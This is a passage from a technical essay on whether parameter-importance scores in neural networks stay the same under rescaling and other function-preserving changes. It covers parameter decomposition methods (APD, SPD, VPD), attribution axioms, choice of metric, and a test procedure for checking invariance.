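Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, replace the Fisher scores with the gradient of the size of the model's output, so that the method works without labels. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) instead describes the change as dividing each Fisher ratio by the largest ratio in the same layer. Both versions are invariant to rescaling, provided that the first still compares the forgotten data with the rest. The scale then cancels within each weight's ratio, and dividing one invariant ratio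 by another gives an invariant result.

### Pairing gradients with components

Some interpretability researchers try to divide a network's parameters into components that each carry out one step of its computation. Each component is a list of numbers, one per parameter, and need not correspond to a single neuron or layer. The components add up to the original weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which looks for components that are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input.

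To decide which components an input needs, APD multiplies the gradient of each output by the component and adds up the products. For component P_c and outputs f_o, the attribution is

A_c(x) = √(average over o of (Σ_i P_c,i·∂f_o/∂θ_i)²).

Removing the component changes the weights by −P_c, so the attribution pairs a gradient with a displacement and is invariant to rescaling. In the small network, suppose the two components are the two neurons, (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3). The output's gradient is (1, 2, 3, 1), so the attributions are 4 and 6. Rescaling doesn't change them.

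Removing the neurons changes the output by 2 and 3. The attributions are twice as large because any sum over both sides of a neuron double-counts. Braun and colleagues warn of a more serious error in attention layers, where a saturated head can have a gradient near zero even though removing part of it would matter.

### From gradients to learned ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradients with a learned estimate of how much of each component can be removed. SPD splits every weight matrix into rank-one components, each the product of a column vector U and a row vector V. A small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. SPD then multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1, which leaves it unchanged when g = 1 and can shrink it by any amount, or remove it, when g = 0.

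Training requires the output to stay nearly the same under these random removals, and a penalty pushes the g values down. A piece should therefore keep high importance only if the network needs it for that input.

The stated reasons for the change are accuracy and practicality, not invariance, which APD's attribution already had. If inaccurate gradient estimates pick the wrong components, APD trains those components to do what other components should do. APD also requires the user to guess how many components to use for each input, and its results were very sensitive to this number. Each of its components takes up as much memory as the whole network.

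SPD recovered the known structure of several toy networks, including some that APD could not decompose correctly. But Bushnaq and colleagues changed several parts of the method at once, so the improvement does not show that gradient attributions alone caused APD's failures.

The latest version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026). In addition to random removals, it searches for the permitted combination of removals that damages the output most. Their decomposition of a language model with 67 million parameters used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were important at each position in the text.

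The learned importance values were independent of scale but still missed some combinations of removals that matter. The divergence between the original and reduced models' predictions rose from 0.83 when the adversarial search took 20 steps to 25.3 when it took 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue, however, that complete robustness to such a search is not necessarily desirable.

### Which training terms depend on the scale

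The training objective also determines which components the method finds, so the whole decomposition may not be invariant even if the attribution is. The table shows the result of applying the transformation rule to each term, assuming the components are rescaled with the network.

| Term in the objective | Methods | Unchanged by rescaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference between the weights and the sum of the components | APD, SPD | Only if it is zero |
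| Output error with only the most attributed components | APD | Yes |
| Error in the hidden signals (optional) | APD | No |
| Simplicity penalty on the components' singular values | APD | No |
| Output error under random removals | SPD, VPD | Yes |
| Output error under adversarial removals | VPD | Yes |
| Penalty on the importance values | SPD, VPD | Yes |
| Penalty on how often each piece is important | VPD | Yes |
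| Squared size of the weights left over by the pieces | VPD | Only if it is zero |

The removal terms pass the test for the same reason as weight masks. The adversarial search does too, because it adjusts only the multipliers on the pieces.

The squared difference fails because it treats every stored weight as having the same units. If the components account for only 90% of u₁ in the small network, the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. In the copy rescaled by 10, the same 10% shortfall gives a squared error of 2² = 4. For v₁, the squared error from a 10% shortfall falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. Training on the rescaled copy would therefore prioritize matching u₁ much more than v₁.

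APD's simplicity penalty sums powers of the singular values of each component's matrices. With a power of 1, the penalty is 2 + 1 = 3 for the first neuron and 1 + 3 = 4 for the second. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 raises its penalty to 20.1, so it now counts as the more complex of the two components.

Braun and colleagues want APD to ignore any change of parameters that leaves the underlying algorithm the same, but they say it still depends on how the computation is divided between layers. They attribute this to APD's penalty on the rank of each component's matrices, since a computation spread over several layers can have a higher total rank. Rescaling does not change these ranks, but it does change the singular values, which APD penalizes in place of the rank because the rank is not differentiable.

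SPD needs no simplicity penalty, because its pieces have rank one by construction. Dropping the penalty removes one source of scale dependence, although Bushnaq and colleagues dropped it to simplify tuning and avoid shrinking the components. They acknowledge that SPD still favours computations within a single layer.

For APD and SPD, the smallest fix is to balance the network before decomposing it, so that training starts from the same weights whichever copy the user has. For VPD, dropping the penalty on leftover weights may be enough. The method already treats the leftover as unimportant and includes it in the removal tests, so the output errors penalize any leftover that matters. Whether training would still work well without the penalty is unknown.

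VPD uses a second measure of activity to examine individual pieces. It is the norm of U times the product of V and the incoming signal. The scale of a piece can move freely between U and V, and including the norm keeps the measure from changing when it does. The measure still depends on the scale of the network itself.

Suppose two pieces of a value matrix have the same product of V and the signal, and each writes to two attention heads. The norms of their contributions to the heads are (3, 4) and (1, 5), so their total norms are 5 and 5.1. Doubling the first head's value weights and halving its output weights changes the total norms to 7.2 and 5.4, which reverses their order. Many attention pieces in the 67-million-parameter model span several heads, so their order could change in the same way. Taking the norm of W·U instead of U, where W is the attention layer's output matrix, would cancel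 each head's scale.

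## What should a principled importance measure be required to satisfy?

A well-known invariance requirement applies to methods that explain a prediction by scoring input features, such as the pixels of an image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls it implementation invariance: a method must give the same attributions for any two functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks that give the same output for every input. An attribution assigns credit for the output to the input features, so it should not depend on how the network computes that output. Training might have ended at either of two weight settings that compute the same function, and the explanation should be the same for both.

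Input gradients satisfy this axiom, but some popular methods, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, do not. These two methods replace derivatives with finite differences and pass them back through the layers. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the chain rule does not hold for finite differences in general, so the scores can depend on the network's intermediate steps.

### From inputs to parameters

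The implementation invariance axiom can't be applied directly to parameters. Two equivalent networks have the same inputs, so we can compare a pixel's score across them, but they may have different parameters, or even different numbers of parameters, so a parameter in one may have no counterpart in the other. A parameter score also has to depend on the implementation, because the parameters are the implementation.

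Two networks of the same shape can compute the same function even when their neurons contribute different amounts. With (u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂) set to either (2, 1, 1, 3) or (2, 0, 1, 5), the small network computes 5x for positive x and 0 otherwise. At x = 1, removing the first neuron lowers the output from 5 to 3 under the first setting and changes nothing under the second. A score that agrees with ablation must therefore rate the first neuron differently in the two networks.

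Rescaling can't turn one of these networks into the other, because it preserves the products u₁v₁ and u₂v₂. Two ReLU neurons whose incoming weights point in the same direction compute the same feature up to scale, so one can also make the other's contribution to the output. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* calls this a neuron collision.

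The parameter version of the axiom therefore has to be the weaker condition that defines an invariant score, that corresponding parts get equal scores. To use this as a test, we have to specify:

1. the family of function-preserving changes;
2. the parts that the score ranks, which must keep their identity under those changes;
3. the intervention whose effect the score estimates, and its baseline.

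The implemented estimator, like the formula, should be invariant. Decisions based on the scores should also be stable, and the scores should agree with measured effects.

### A declared family of changes

Weight-times-gradient is invariant to rescaling but not to basis mixing. For example, if the small network had no ReLUs, rotating both u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 3) clockwise by 45 degrees would leave its output at 5 for x = 1 but change the scores from (2, 2, 3, 3) to (6, 6, −1, −1). Calling weight-times-gradient "invariant" is ambiguous unless we name the family of transformations. We also can't require invariance under every symmetry, because nobody has a complete list. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters et al., 2026) describes whether the known symmetries are complete as an open question and notes that ReLU networks have some beyond rescaling. For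 attention, however, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) builds on a companion paper that completely characterizes the symmetries within heads.

A family of symmetries that suits one architecture can be too small for another. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue in *Hide & Seek* that existing sharpness measures fail for transformers because attention has much richer symmetries than earlier architectures.

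The family can also be too large. Zhao and colleagues construct changes that preserve a network's outputs only on one batch of examples. If a layer has more neurons than the batch has examples, they can change one neuron and adjust the outgoing weights of others to compensate. For example, take

y = v₁·ReLU(x) + v₂·ReLU(x − 1)

with v = (1, 1) and a single example, x = 2. The output is 3, and it is still 3 if v changes to (0, 3). At x = 3, however, the two networks output 5 and 6. Requiring invariance here would force the first neuron to keep its score even though it no longer does anything. The family should therefore contain only changes that preserve the output for every input, and algebra has to establish this, because a check on a small batch can't.

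### Parts that keep their identity

A ReLU neuron remains identifiable under rescaling because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. A LoRA product BA has no nonlinearity between B and A, so its internal coordinates can no longer be identified individually after full basis mixing.

Suppose BA has two internal coordinates, each consisting of one column of B and the corresponding row of A. Rotating the basis by one degree leaves BA unchanged and barely alters either coordinate, so it is natural to match each coordinate with itself before and after the rotation. Invariance then requires both scores to stay the same. After 90 such rotations, coordinate 1 contains the column and row that coordinate 2 had at the start. Its score has not changed at any step, so the two coordinates must have had equal scores at the start.

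The same argument works for any pair of coordinates. A score that is invariant under full basis mixing, and depends on a coordinate's contents rather than its position, must therefore give every coordinate the same value, so it cannot rank them. Measuring the effect of deletion does not help, because Kim proves that, depending on the basis, deleting one labelled coordinate can change BA by any amount no smaller than BA's smallest nonzero singular value.

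We can therefore either score the whole product or fix a basis and say how we chose it. The architecture sometimes narrows the choice of basis. Rotary position embeddings, which many language models use to encode word order, restrict how query and key coordinates can mix, although each head can still be rescaled.

### A stated intervention and baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues observe that blaming a cause implicitly compares the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. An attribution therefore needs a baseline to represent absence, such as a black image. A gradient alone has no baseline. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

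Symmetries can move the baseline from which importance is measured. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested input explanations in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same images with values from −1 to 0. They kept the weights and changed the first-layer biases to cancel the shift, so both networks made the same predictions. Raw gradients gave identical explanations for the two networks, but gradient-times-input did not.

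Shifting an input changes gradient-times-input but not the gradient, because a shift moves zero without stretching the coordinate. For example, a network that computes 2x on an input of 3 and one that computes 2x + 2 on an input of 2 both output 6 and have a gradient of 2, but gradient-times-input is 6 in the first and 4 in the second. Rescaling a weight has the opposite effect. It stretches the coordinate and leaves zero in place, so the gradient changes but its product with the weight does not.

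Implementation invariance does not cover this test, because the two networks compute different functions of their stored inputs. Their outputs agree only when we pair each image with its shifted copy, just as parameter scores agree only after we match corresponding parts.

Integrated gradients failed the test with a baseline of zero but passed with a black image, because the darkest pixel value shifted with the data. The black baseline failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform shift. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) argues that it is unfair to keep the zero baseline fixed while everything else shifts. It reports that repeating the experiment with the zero baseline shifted by the same uniform amount leaves the explanation unchanged.

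The same repair works for the earlier layer-normalization example, in which adding 5 to one input's weight in every neuron raised a score from 0.2 to 0.7. If the baseline also moves from 0 to 5, the score stays at 0.2. Someone who has only the shifted network can't know about the 5, but can use the average of that input's weights over the layer as the baseline. This average shifts with the weights and scales with them if the whole matrix is multiplied by a constant. It would not work as a baseline for ordinary ReLU neurons, because each has its own scale.

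General axioms do not determine the path along which to integrate gradients, so the user has to specify it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) considers the function x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). Integrating along the straight line gives both features a score of 0, while a detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1) gives scores of 1 and −1. Both methods are implementation-invariant, and both sets of scores add up to the correct total change of 0.

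### Which metric?

Kristiadi and colleagues dispute that raw gradients lack invariance. They argue that a gradient's size stays the same if the metric, the rule that assigns lengths to steps, is transformed along with the weights. One unit of the rescaled u₁ is then a tenth as long as one unit of the original, so the gradient's size is 0.1/0.1 = 1, as before. Since this holds for any metric, they conclude that invariance should not decide which metric to use.

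The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that we know which coordinates came first. Kristiadi and colleagues study changes of coordinates and leave symmetries to future work. When the rescaling is a symmetry, someone who downloads the rescaled network has no record of the factor of 10 and will treat one unit of every stored weight as the same length. The original and rescaled files will give the same answer only if the metric can be computed from the network itself.

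The table compares three metrics on the small network at x = 1. Each score is the size of a weight's gradient divided by the length of one unit of that weight under the metric. The second set of scores uses only the copy in which the first neuron is rescaled by 10.

| Length of a small step in a weight | Original scores (u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂) | Scores from the rescaled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the stored number | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 0.1, 20, 3, 1 |
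| Change as a fraction of the weight | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Change in the network's output | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Under the fractional metric, a weight's importance score is the absolute value of the weight times its gradient. The output metric resembles the one in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, which measures a step by how much it changes the outputs on a sample and removes directions that only move along the rescaling orbit. Both metrics are invariant to rescaling, but the fractional metric ranks the neurons, while the output metric gives every weight the same score.

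Kristiadi and colleagues are therefore right that invariance can't determine which metric to use. The intervention being studied can justify a metric. The fractional metric is appropriate for predicting the effect of shrinking each weight by the same percentage, while the output metric is better for comparing steps that change the outputs equally.

### When a score should depend on the coordinates

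One justification for treating a one-unit change in any stored weight as the same distance is that plain gradient descent does so. Its step is the learning rate times the gradient, so raw gradient magnitude correctly ranks weights by how far the next step will move them. An invariant score could not do this, because the ranking differs between rescaled copies of the same network.

Kim derives how much one step changes the product of two paired blocks. For a single neuron with incoming weight u, outgoing weight v and learning rate η, rescaled by c, the change in uv is

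−η(c²·u·g_v + v·g_u/c²) + η²·g_u·g_v,

where g_u and g_v are the gradients before rescaling. For the first neuron, with η = 0.01, the product falls by about 0.05 when c = 1 and by about 4 when c = 10. These are correct predictions about two networks that compute the same function now but won't after the next step.

This defence applies only to plain gradient descent. In standard Adam, the first step moves every weight with a clearly nonzero gradient by about the learning rate, however large the gradient is, so raw gradients do not predict which weights will move most.

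The defence also does not cover claims about the current function. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) holds that a statistic must be invariant if it is presented as a property of the model's function, but not if it is presented as a property of one chosen coordinate system. Someone who ranks heads by raw gradients could therefore claim that the next training step would change the top-ranked heads most, but not that the model relies on them most.

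### Invariance of the estimator

A proof that an importance formula is invariant does not establish that the program computing it is also invariant. *MCIR* (2026), which introduces a method for scoring interdependent input features, explicitly distinguishes the two. Its exact score is unchanged by any suitable invertible re-encoding of the variables, while the estimate computed from data has a different, monotone invariance.

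Damping causes a similar gap in the score that divides a weight's squared gradient by its Fisher score F. Adding a fixed constant λ to the denominator, as Kim notes, turns the ratio into

g²/(F + c²λ)

after the weight is multiplied by c. With g = 1, F = 1 and λ = 0.01, the ratio is 0.99 in the original network and 0.5 when c = 10. Using λ/w² in place of λ would restore the invariance for nonzero weights, because the damping term would then shrink at the same rate as F.

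Karasan studies a case in which the measured quantity is invariant but the reference used to judge it is not. Parallel analysis estimates how many directions in a model's hidden signals carry structure by comparing the variance along each direction with the variance that remains after shuffling every coordinate separately across tokens.

Suppose the signals have a variance of 3 in one direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction. If the coordinates line up with these directions, shuffling changes little, so the largest reference variance is about 3 and no direction stands out. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, each has a variance of 2. Shuffling removes the correlation between them, so the largest reference variance falls to about 2 and the direction with variance 3 stands out.

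In a control experiment on language models, function-preserving changes of basis altered the number of selected directions for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, although the observed variances stayed the same. The full procedure used this number to decide whether a retrieved text contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and a median of 26% of those decisions changed. Repeating the shuffles with different random seeds changed none of 1,200 decisions, so random noise did not cause these changes.

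Karasan proves that no reference built only from the observed signals can simultaneously preserve each coordinate's distribution, rotate consistently with the coordinates, and remove the correlations between coordinates.

### Stable decisions and measured effects

Invariance is necessary for claims about the function but far from sufficient. A score that gives every parameter the value 1 is invariant under every change in any family, as is its estimator, but it contains no information about importance. A random ranking assigned to storage positions also passes the rescaling test, because rescaling does not move any weights.

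Stable scores and stable decisions are separate requirements. A tiny change in a score can alter a decision if two components are nearly tied at the cutoff, while large changes among the top scores may not affect which low-scoring components are removed. Kim therefore recommends reporting both kinds of stability.

Asiaee rescaled the 256 neurons in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier by factors from 0.01 to 100, then kept the highest-scoring half. Variance times squared outgoing weights, which is invariant to this rescaling, selected the same 128 neurons every time. Variance alone selected sets that shared about 66 neurons, compared with 64 expected by chance. When Asiaee swapped internal signals between examples, the network reduced using the invariant score agreed with the original 13 percentage points more often than the one reduced using variance alone.

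To find out whether a stable ranking is also a good one, we have to carry out the intervention and compare the measured effects with the scores. For removal, this means ablating components in the original network before any retraining.

Asiaee's experiments on DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, show why the timing and location matter. After pruning the last feed-forward layer and retraining for ten epochs, all six selection methods finished within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62% accuracy. Random selection produced the best single result, 85.30%. Accuracy with one method, which replaces each removed neuron with a combination of the remaining ones, was below 5% before retraining but recovered fully. Random selection kept accuracy above 83% even without retraining, so this layer is probably too redundant to show which ranking is best.

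Two simple checks can catch serious errors. A part of the network whose removal changes the output should not score zero, and a part whose removal never changes the output should not score high. The constant score fails the second check. Weight-times-gradient can fail the first when the loss is at a minimum, and path-magnitude can fail the second when a neuron never switches on.

Ablation is also an imperfect standard. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms partly because removing pixels creates unnatural images, and they could not tell a bad explanation from a model's unusual response to such an image. Removing a component similarly puts a network in a state that did not occur in training, and removing one of two interchangeable components may have no effect. Ablating some components in groups, and trying both zero and average values as replacements, helps show whether a disagreement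 comes from the score or from the ablation.

### A test procedure

The following procedure is based on Kim's checklist, with additions in steps 1, 4 and 7.

1. Write down what the score is supposed to predict, including the intervention, the baseline and the parts it ranks.
2. Choose a family of changes and prove by algebra that they preserve the function. If the component has no exact symmetry, report that and stop.
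3. Apply the changes at Kim's three strengths, from mild (factors of 0.5 to 2) to aggressive (0.125 to 10). Check the outputs before looking at any gradients. By default, Kim's code rejects a run if any output score moves by more than 0.01 or if more than 0.1% of predictions change.
4. Compute the scores with the same code that the real application uses, including its damping, sampling and thresholds. Use the same examples and random seeds for every copy.
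5. Compare the scores using their rank correlation, the overlap at the actual cutoff and the ratio of their averages. Then make the actual decision with each set of scores, and compare both the selected parts and the resulting performance.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a score that is invariant to the tested changes. If it also varies, look for an error in the code or in the matching of parts.
7. Measure the stated intervention on a sample of parts, and check that the score predicts its effects better than a random ranking does.

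If decisions stay the same at all three strengths, Kim considers the score usable as evidence about the function under the tested symmetry. If they change only at the strongest setting, the score may still be usable with a stated convention for fixing the scale. If they change even at the mildest setting, Kim recommends either balancing the weights first or switching to an invariant score.

Comparing the original network with a balanced copy then shows whether the model's existing imbalance affected the decision. That imbalance may be smaller than the mildest setting.
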